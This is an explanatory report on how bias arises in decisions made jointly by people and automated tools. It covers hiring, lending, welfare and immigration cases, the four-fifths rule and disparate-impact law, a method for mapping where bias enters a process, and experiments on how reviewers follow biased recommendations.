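# Bias in human-machine decision teams: human review, organisational risk management and the division of responsibility for fairness

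## Human-machine decisions and the kinds of bias they can carry

Employers, banks, welfare offices and courts often use a machine's score or recommendation to help them make decisions about people. A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated tool that together produce such a decision. Bias in the team is a systematic tilt for or against some group, unlike random error, which evens out over many cases. Bias can come from the software, from the person who reads its output, or from the organisation's rules and habits.

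Suppose a logistics company advertises for warehouse supervisors and receives 300 résumés. Software scores each résumé from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles the résumés of people who did well in such jobs. A recruiter then reads the résumés alongside their scores and decides whom to interview. The software is the tool, and the recruiter is the reviewer, the person who sees the tool's output and can accept, change or reject it. An override is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the tool's recommendation. The logistics company is the deployer, because it uses the tool to make decisions about people, and the firm that built and sold the tool is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The applicant is the consumer, a term that here covers anyone the decision is about, including borrowers and benefit claimants, although an applicant has usually bought nothing and had no say in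 choosing the tool.

### Three sources of bias

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sorts bias into statistical, human and systemic categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published this guide as its Special Publication 1270.

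Statistical bias arises when the data behind a tool do not represent the people it will score, or when the model simplifies them badly. It can happen without anyone being prejudiced. If most of the supervisors in the developer's data were men, the data will contain few examples of a career path more common among women, such as one through shop management, and the tool may score that path too low. A tool can also base its scores on irrelevant details. Schwartz and colleagues recount an investigation by the German broadcaster BR24 into a hiring system that drew up personality profiles from video. The investigation found that candidates scored higher when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them.

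Human bias lies in how people perceive information and fill in what is missing. The recruiter sees an address in a poor district and, with no other evidence, assumes the candidate will turn up late. NIST's plain-language summary of the guide gives a similar example from policing, where a person's neighbourhood affects how readily the authorities suspect them. Much of this is unconscious, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of a bias does not give people control over it. This is a reason to be cautious about awareness training as a remedy.

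Systemic bias comes from an institution's procedures, often without ill will, because most people are following the existing rules. Suppose a company rejects every résumé with a gap of more than a year, under a rule older than its hiring software. The rule falls hardest on women who left work to raise children and on people who have been seriously ill, and neither a better model nor a fairer recruiter would remove that bias.

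In practice the categories overlap. After ten years of the gap rule, the company's records of successful supervisors contain almost nobody with a gap. A developer who fits a tool to those records builds the rule into the scores, and the recruiter who sees a low score may mistake it for independent confirmation that gaps are a bad sign.

Bias can also enter when a tool passes from developer to deployer. Several US cities used an algorithm as a full assessment for allocating housing to homeless people, though its developers had designed it only for pre-screening. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the developers began to phase it out as a result.

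### How reviewers misuse a score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without giving enough weight to other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, describe it as overreliance that persists even when other sources give "warning signals". The recruiter shows this bias if she rejects a candidate because the tool gave a score of 35, even though the résumé lists six years of running a warehouse. The tool may well be right more often than she is, but her mistake is to let the score decide a case where the résumé is strong evidence against it.

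Selective adherence means following the tool more readily when its output fits what the reviewer already believes about a group. Suppose the recruiter thinks older people cannot keep up with warehouse work. She accepts a low score for a man of 58 at once, but when a man of 30 gets the same score, she rereads his application and sometimes invites him. Every rejection of an older man agrees with the tool, so an auditor who checked those files one at a time would find nothing odd. The bias appears only when someone compares how she treats the two age groups.

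The opposite of overreliance is undue distrust of the tool. In *From satisficing to artificing*, a study based on interviews with front-line public servants, Snow uses "algorithm aversion" to describe staff who ignore a tool, as distinct from those who defer to it and those who combine it with their own judgement. Reviewers are there to catch the tool's mistakes, so an override is not in itself a sign of aversion. But a reviewer who discards sound scores makes decisions less fair wherever the tool was less biased than her unaided judgement.

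Two recruiters can produce the same list of invitations, skewed against women, in different ways. The first uses a tool that underrates women and accepts its scores. The second uses a tool that treats men and women alike, but she overrides it mostly against women. The first recruiter's employer needs a better tool, or a reviewer with the time and information to disagree with it. Retraining the tool would not help the second recruiter's employer, because the bias comes from her overrides.

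### The human in the loop

Law and company policy came to treat a "human in the loop", a person who considers the tool's output before the final decision, as a safeguard. A person can notice facts the model never received, and others can ask that person for reasons and hold them to account. Schwartz and colleagues point out that many governance frameworks, including the US Food and Drug Administration's principles for medical devices, associate human involvement with lower risk than full automation.

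They write that relying on "downstream professionals", such as recruiters, doctors or caseworkers who receive a tool's output, to govern automated processes in complex social systems "is not a viable approach". Their reasons concern the position organisations put these people in. A recruiter knows about hiring, but she played no part in building the tool and may not have been trained to govern it. Her employer may never have said who has authority over the outcome. A score that looks objective eases the pressure on her own, more subjective judgement, and it can hide a prejudice she does not know she has. Developers may assume that the experts' own methods have been tested more than they have, so each side can end up relying on a check that the other is not making.

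Schwartz and colleagues list a human in the loop among the practices that help to reduce bias, and warn only that high hopes for human oversight fail "without significant procedural and cultural support". Their guide reviews existing research and reports no new experiment, and they concede that most of the literature on human oversight concerns automation older than machine learning. The guide gives an employer good reason not to assume that the recruiter will catch the tool's errors, but it gives no estimate of how often she does.

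### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An organisation can begin to check whether its process favours one group by comparing how often each group receives a favourable decision. The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Suppose the 300 applicants are 200 men and 100 women, and the recruiter invites 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70.

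The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. In the text that the EEOC (2024) maintains, each group is compared with the group that has the highest rate. The ratio for the recruiter's invitations is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Inviting three more women would have raised it to 0.80.

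The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A low ratio may mean little when the numbers are small. If a firm invites three of ten men and one of five women, the ratio is 0.67 and the rule flags a disadvantage to women. If it invites one more woman, women have the higher rate, the ratio for men is 0.75, and the rule flags a disadvantage to men. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.90, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Schwartz and colleagues note that US appeals courts disagree on whether a claimant must show practical as well as statistical significance.

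A ratio for the whole process does not show where the gap arose. If the tool recommended 60 men and 21 women and the recruiter accepted every recommendation, the ratio of 0.70 came from the tool. If it recommended 60 men and 30 women, its own ratio was 1, and the recruiter produced the 0.70 by turning down nine of the women. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine the parts of a process if the overall result, or "bottom line", passes. A biased tool could therefore go unnoticed for years because recruiters' decisions happened to offset its bias. Group ratios can also miss harm to individuals. Even where the group figures look equal, a disabled applicant may do badly on an assessment because of the disability, which US law calls "screen out".

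The rule is based on the legal idea of disparate impact, which is discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of the trait itself. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing test score. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

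A claim under that statute has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

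The Office, which advises the US executive branch on the law, also concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, they push employers towards decisions based on race by imposing liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office would also lower the employer's burden at the second step. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose.

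Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, NT Lakis reported in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned a final rescission for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal the statute. Private claimants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers could still use 0.80 as an internal warning threshold.

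### Standards of fairness that conflict

Equal selection rates are one possible standard. An organisation might instead want equal error rates, so that a suitable woman is as likely to be recommended as a suitable man, and an unsuitable woman as likely as an unsuitable man. Or it might want scores to be equally accurate, so that a given score or recommendation means the same likelihood of success whoever receives it. An organisation usually cannot meet all three standards at once.

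Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well. In both groups, the tool recommends 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable ones, so it makes errors at the same rate in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable and recommended | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 10 | 14 |
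| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those recommended who are suitable | 80% | 63% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but the other two measures differ. The selection-rate ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, and a recommended person from group B is less likely to be suitable than one from group A. The company could equalise the selection rates by recommending twelve more people from group B, but any choice of twelve would change that group's error rates. A tool that made no mistakes would meet the standards for error rates and the accuracy of recommendations, yet it would still select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A tool can meet all three standards if the groups contain the same proportion of suitable people. Schwartz and colleagues describe such exceptions as "highly constrained special cases", though they add that an organisation can reduce bias while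 keeping good performance.

The company cannot choose among the standards by arithmetic, because each rests on a different view of what it owes its applicants. Equal selection rates make most sense to someone who doubts the count of suitable people, perhaps because it comes from ratings by managers who favoured group A. Equal error rates appeal to someone who trusts that count and cares most that suitable people have the same chance whatever their group. Equal accuracy matters especially to the recruiter, who would otherwise have reason to trust the same recommendation less for one group.

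The law limits how an employer may act on its choice. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had outperformed the others, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results, and that discarding them was itself disparate treatment. Schwartz and colleagues caution that technical corrections that use demographic data carry more legal risk in regulated fields such as employment and consumer finance. Within those limits the choice is a value judgement made by someone in the organisation, whether a head of recruitment who sets a policy or an analyst who picks a cut-off score. If the logistics company accepts the cut-off that came with the software, it adopts the developer's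 judgement.

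## Mapping a decision process to find where people and procedures add bias

Before a reviewer reads a case, someone has already shaped the decision by choosing what the tool predicts, the cut-off score, which cases a person will review, what the reviewer will see and how long the review can take. Schwartz and colleagues observe that people working to reduce bias still concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook human and institutional sources. An organisation can look for those sources by mapping the whole process, including the steps that nobody thinks of as decisions.

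### How to draw the map

Few people can draw such a map from memory. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from a German institute for internet research, concluded that no person or institution had a complete overview of the automated lending process. Some bank employees did not know whether their system ran on fixed rules or on AI. A map copied from the policy manual is likely to miss steps, so it is safer to work from finished cases:

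1. Pick about twenty recent cases, including some that no person opened.
2. Trace each case back from the decision to the first data anyone collected, and ask the staff at each stage what they saw and did.
3. Mark every point where a different choice could have changed the outcome. Write down what the choice was, who made it, how it could disadvantage a group and what record would show whether it did.
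4. Count how many people from each group enter and leave each stage.

The counts matter because small gaps multiply across stages. Suppose the logistics company's software passes 120 of the 200 male applicants and 48 of the 100 female applicants to the recruiter, who invites 60 of those men and 21 of those women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.80 at the first stage and about 0.88 at the second, so neither stage falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.70, which does.

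### Choosing what to predict and where to cut

Organisations often want to predict something they cannot measure directly, such as need or merit, so they use data they already have as a stand-in. The best-known example of a bad stand-in comes from a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses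 than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found this problem by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, taken from health records. A test of how well the tool predicted costs would not have exposed it. An organisation therefore needs to record what its tool predicts and why, and compare the tool's scores with at least one other measure of what it cares about.

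The résumé software could have a similar fault. Suppose its developer counted a supervisor as successful only if she stayed for three years. A woman who ran a warehouse well and left after two years to have a child would then count as a failure. The logistics company may never learn that the developer chose this definition unless it asks.

The deployer usually chooses the cut-off, often based on how many cases its staff can handle. Suppose a cut-off of 60 produces the 120 men and 48 women above. If the company lowers it to 50, the software might pass 150 men and 69 women. The ratio at that stage would rise from 0.80 to 0.92, but the recruiter would have 51 more résumés to read. The company can see this trade-off only if it keeps every applicant's score and calculates the ratio at several cut-offs before choosing one.

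### Deciding whose cases reach a person

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. In the lending process that HIIG describes, a traffic-light system approves green applications, rejects red ones and sends only yellow ones to a risk analyst. The analyst can allow for circumstances that the rules handle badly, such as a temporary fall in income during parental leave, or property that could serve as security. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide green or red cases.

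Some applicants get exceptions to the rules. One adviser told the researchers about parents on leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until the adviser asked and a caseworker said to process the application manually. If advisers ask more readily for customers who resemble themselves, the exceptions will go mostly to one group, and testing the scoring model will not reveal this. A bank could detect it from a log of referrals and exceptions, broken down by group, together with a random sample of the red cases that no analyst saw.

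In fraud control, human review is often a burden for the people being reviewed rather than a second chance. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists a UK system that flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light. A couple given a red light has reason to fear the human review that follows.

This kind of selection did serious damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority used a risk model to pick applications for manual checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who carried out the checks received no information about why the model had given a family a high score, so they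 could not tell whether the score was based on anything relevant.

A strict recovery rule then made the consequences much worse, because parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole allowance. Suppose two families each fail to document €200 of a €10,000 allowance. If officials check only one of them, that family owes €10,000 and the other owes nothing. Unequal checking therefore led to unequal debts, even though the recovery rule did not mention nationality.

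A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. Official findings establish that nationality was used in a discriminatory way and that the recovery rule was harsh, but they do not show that the model caused the whole affair. Fraud teams also stopped payments to parents because of the childminding agency they used, which would have caused harm even without a risk score.

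### Assembling the evidence

Someone has to present the evidence before a reviewer can weigh it, and language models now do some of this work by summarising long files. In 2024 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that decision-makers given the summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool.

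The finding on quality covers only summaries that passed a prior check, in which technical specialists read every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups of decision-makers, but the pilot logged only 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group, too few to test fully for differences by other characteristics.

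The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Norris (2026). The question was how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and said that the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback. Norris did not mention a specialist check of each summary before use, the safeguard that caught the 9% in the pilot.

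A legal opinion reported by EIN, an information service on immigration law, argues that tools like the asylum tool write new text for the decision-maker rather than just index the source. The decision-maker can then read a summary in place of the original. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that omissions may affect cases in ways "neither transparent nor predictable". Both criticisms concern risk, and neither shows that the asylum tool has disadvantaged a particular group.

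Research on other kinds of file gives some reason to take the risk seriously. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, then had language models summarise both. The versions differed only in gender, so Rickman could attribute consistent differences between the summaries to gender rather than need. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, and its summaries of the male versions dwelt more on physical and mental health. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of the measures. Both models date from 2024, so a council cannot infer from the results how a current model behaves. But the results show that the choice of model can matter, and a council could repeat the test on any model it plans to buy.

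Newer or larger models are not automatically safer. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined open-source models' summaries of life-story interviews and found differences by race and gender that larger models did not necessarily remove. Summaries stressed work for Black women and leisure for white women, and they were much less likely to identify self-awareness as a value for Black men. The models also underemphasised emotionally weighty events, which may be the most important facts in an asylum or social-care file.

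Even a careful reviewer cannot correct for what a summary leaves out if she cannot see that it is missing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have each had a serious fall that entitles them to home care, but the summaries mention the fall for only 95 of the men and 80 of the women. The reviewer treats everyone alike and grants care whenever a summary mentions a fall, so she approves 95% of the men and 80% of the women. An auditor who compares her decisions with the summaries will find no mistakes. To find the omissions, the auditor has to compare the summaries with the original files.

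*LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) offers a way to organise that comparison. It evaluates summaries of medical research by how much information about age groups they retain, omit or invent. An organisation could do the same for the facts that decide its own cases, such as falls in care records or periods of employment in résumés, and break the results down by group. This requires storing the source, the summary and the version of the model that wrote it.

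### Workload and the cost of disagreeing

A rule that staff must read the original résumé protects candidates only if staff have time to follow it. A recruiter with 168 résumés and one seven-hour day can spend two and a half minutes on each. That may be enough for a candidate who has moved from deputy supervisor to supervisor, but a candidate who has foreign qualifications, or who learned the same skills in shop management, takes longer to assess. If the recruiter relies on the score when time runs short, these candidates are harmed most. The manager who set the deadline may not have seen it as a decision about fairness. Logging the time spent on each file and whether the recruiter opened the full résumé, then comparing the results across groups, would show the deadline's effects.

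Disagreeing with the tool can also take more work than agreeing with it. A Home Office system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024) reported that officials were using it on asylum seekers facing removal action, a group of about 41,000 people. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the system after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

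Neither difference depends on nationality, sex or race, but both can widen a gap that the tool creates. Suppose a tool recommends action against 1,000 people from each of two groups, wrongly in 50 cases from group A and 150 from group B. If reviewers can reject a recommendation without extra effort and correct 80% of the errors, 10 people in group A and 30 in group B still wrongly face action. If reviewers must explain each rejection in writing and correct only half of the errors, those numbers rise to 25 and 75. The gap grows from 20 people to 50, although the reviewers treat both groups alike. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly recommendations sway reviewers in practice.

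The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, records the Home Office's account of IPIC. The department said that IPIC uses written rules and no trained model, and that it only helps staff decide which case to take up first. The department also said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that an acceptance triggers no action until a member of staff enters it in another system. Even if all of this is true, rejecting a recommendation could still take more work than accepting one. The absence of a rejection target also does not rule out pressure to clear cases, and Privacy International argues that backlogs and casework targets make rubber-stamping likely.

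Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC recommends. According to Privacy International, training materials refer to recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and the scheme that gives EU citizens residence rights. The Home Office denied that IPIC recommends whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and the commissioner accepted its account. However, the commissioner was ruling on which documents the department could withhold, and did not decide whether the process was fair.

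The claim that officials rubber-stamp the recommendations remains an allegation. Lawyers for migrants, quoted by Privacy International, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. In August 2025 the group asked the commissioner to investigate. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. As of May 2026, the group's account of the complaint gave no outcome. Acceptance rates by nationality, and the results of a second review of accepted cases, would be much better evidence than the wording of a user guide. In its 2023 reply to the freedom-of-information request behind the dispute over documents, the Home Office said that it checks a random sample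 of data from its rules every year. Such a check could find a faulty rule but miss staff who accept its recommendations too readily.

### Correcting records and hearing appeals

Sometimes a reviewer knows that a record is wrong and has no way to change it. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office introduced a new border watch-list system called Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but only the owner of the original data could correct a record in Helios, and the department had provided no dedicated way to report an error. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Staff also had instructions to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify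 the record that needed correcting. The department introduced a temporary reporting system more than a year later, on 25 October 2025.

As a result, border officers wrongly stopped people for extra checks. The commissioner reprimanded the department for inaccurate data and inadequate procedures, but did not find that the errors affected one group more than others. To check this, the department would need the date of each report, the date of each correction and the person's group.

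Appeals need similar records. But people without a lawyer, good English or spare time are less likely to appeal, so a group may file few appeals even if the process made many mistakes about its members. An organisation can check for this by reopening a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

### Feeding old decisions back into the tool

Bias in past decisions can pass into a tool, as with the rule on résumé gaps, and the tool's results can then seem to confirm it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claims, and 10% of the claims in each contain an error. Inspectors check 300 claims in the north and find 30 errors, and check 100 in the south and find 10. If a developer treats every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate in the records is 3% in the north and 1% in the south. A tool trained on those records will send more inspectors north, where they will find more errors,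 which will seem to confirm the tool's predictions.

Campaigners alleged a feedback loop in a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications by risk. They said refusals of applicants from certain countries raised those countries' risk ratings, which led to closer scrutiny and more refusals. According to Privacy International, the Home Office agreed in 2020 to withdraw the tool under threat of litigation, so no court ruled on the claim.

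Amsterdam tried to deal with inherited bias in a welfare tool before launching it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city trained a model, Smart Check, on earlier investigations to select welfare applications for closer review. The model did not use nationality or gender, yet the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Developers reduced the difference by reweighting the training data. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

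Past investigators' choices may explain the first bias, and a different mix of applicants may explain the second, but the results do not prove either. They do show that a correction can work on old records and fail on new cases. An organisation can limit the problem by recording why staff checked each case and by checking a few cases at random. This is harder for employers, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

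### A map of the résumé case

This map applies the method to the logistics company. An organisation that copies it should replace the job titles with the names of its own staff and write beside each step how many people from each group enter and leave that step.

| Step | Choice, and who makes it | How it can disadvantage a group | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Developer defines a "successful" supervisor | Counting only long stays penalises women who left to raise children | Written definition; scores compared with a second measure of performance |
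| 2. Cut-off | Head of recruitment sets the passing score | A high cut-off may remove more women than men | All applicants' scores; selection-rate ratio at several cut-offs |
| 3. Routing | Head of recruitment decides which résumés the recruiter sees | Nobody can rescue a good candidate below the cut-off | Files opened, by group; exceptions and who asked for them; random sample of unopened files |
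| 4. Evidence | Software supplier designs the summary | Summaries may omit relevant experience more often for one group | Original résumé, summary and model version; omissions by group |
| 5. Workload | Recruitment manager sets the deadline | Unusual careers take longer to assess | Minutes per file and full résumés opened, by group |
| 6. Reasons | Recruitment manager decides which choices need an explanation | Extra work for overrides leaves the tool's errors in place | Overrides in each direction, by group; reasons given |
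| 7. Decision | Recruiter accepts or changes the recommendation | She may trust low scores more readily for older applicants | Recommendation and final decision side by side, by group |
| 8. Correction and appeal | Personnel office decides who can challenge a result and how | Applicants with less time or weaker English may not appeal | Dates of requests and corrections; outcomes by group; sample of cases without an appeal |
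| 9. Reuse | Developer and company choose which past decisions train the next version | Old rejections become evidence against similar applicants | Source of each training example; ratios before and after each update |

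## How reviewers respond to a biased recommendation: controlled experiments

Researchers can use a log of recommendations and final decisions to measure how often reviewers agree with a tool, but not whether the tool changed their minds. A recruiter who rejects a 58-year-old man after a low score might have rejected him anyway. To test whether the tool made a difference, researchers can run experiments with invented recommendations. They choose how strongly the recommendations favour one group, decide at random who sees which ones, and compare the choices people make. These experiments are less realistic than actual reviews because the candidates, tasks and stakes are mostly artificial.

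### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. Half were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and exposed participants who were not paying attention.

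A language model wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could match the candidates for quality. The researchers signalled race through names and affiliations, such as a post in an Asian student association. All the candidates had men's names.

Each participant did four rounds. The first had no recommendations, and the other three came in random order:

- In the neutral round, the tool recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
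- In the severely biased round, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.
- In the moderately biased round, it favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had done in a simulation, or favoured non-White candidates equally often.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often White candidates were in the majority. The table compares the share of recommendations that favoured White candidates with the statistical model's estimate of the share of rounds in which people picked a White majority.

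| Recommendations | High-status jobs: tool | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: tool | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
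| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without a tool, or with a neutral one, people showed no significant preference for either group. When the bias was moderate, the rate at which they chose each group did not differ significantly from the tool's. People measurably resisted only severe bias, and even then they followed the tool in 85% to 91% of rounds. It made no significant difference whether the non-White candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

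The 90% is the share of rounds in which people picked two White candidates and one non-White candidate, not the share of non-White candidates they turned down. In 100 rounds for high-status jobs in which the tool recommends only White candidates, people make that choice in 90 rounds and pick one White and two non-White candidates in the other 10. They therefore interview 190 of the 200 White candidates and 110 of the 200 non-White ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. Under moderate bias towards White candidates, the ratio is 0.71, and both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold. With no tool, the ratio is 0.99.

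The experiment shows that people let the tool break ties in favour of one race, even when both recommended candidates on the screen were plainly from the same group. It does not quite show automation bias, because the four candidates were equally good and participants who followed the tool were not ignoring stronger evidence.

Participants who said afterwards that the tool's recommendations were poor were still influenced by them. When the tool recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick a White majority than they were without a tool.

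Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, the effect of severe bias depended on its direction. Bias that matched a common stereotype, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones, changed their choices by only 4 points on average, while bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people discount a prejudice they recognise but miss one they do not expect. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations' importance after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings.

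The researchers also asked all participants to take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into pairs, such as White faces with high status. Many employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening résumés tended to make less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13 points higher.

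The University of Washington announced that bias "dropped 13%" when people took the test first, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. Wilson and colleagues also do not report a significant interaction between task order and the tool's recommendations. The test may have changed whom people preferred without making them more resistant to a biased tool. People's test scores did not help predict their choices.

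Other features of the experiment limit how far its numbers apply to a personnel department. The participants came from an online panel and earned a flat fee, so a bad choice did not reduce their pay. Asked about their experience of hiring or managing staff, they most often answered "a small amount". The researchers allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé to imitate real screening, but a recruiter with more time might read more carefully. Of an initial 2,300 rounds, they dropped 345 in which people had picked the unqualified candidate and another 429 because an error had made some recommendations appear at the wrong rates, which left 1,526. The round without a tool always came first, so practice could have affected comparisons with it. But practice cannot explain why opposite recommendations produced opposite choices, which is the strongest evidence that the tool caused the shift.

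### Professionals who mostly ignored the tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who had money at stake. They followed the tool only slightly more often than chance, whether or not it was biased.

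The applicants were more than 500 members of the public who had first done two tasks that simulated work and borrowing. In the work task, they solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. In the borrowing task, they received a loan that tripled in value and then decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained software to predict the results from each person's age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out those two traits.

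Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. The screen showed the applicants' traits and, if there was a tool, its grade for each trait and for the applicant overall. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair tool that relying on it would not.

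Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and generic tools equally often, and rated them as equally fair despite what the researchers had told them. How much participants said they had relied on the tool was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so an employer cannot measure a tool's influence by asking staff.

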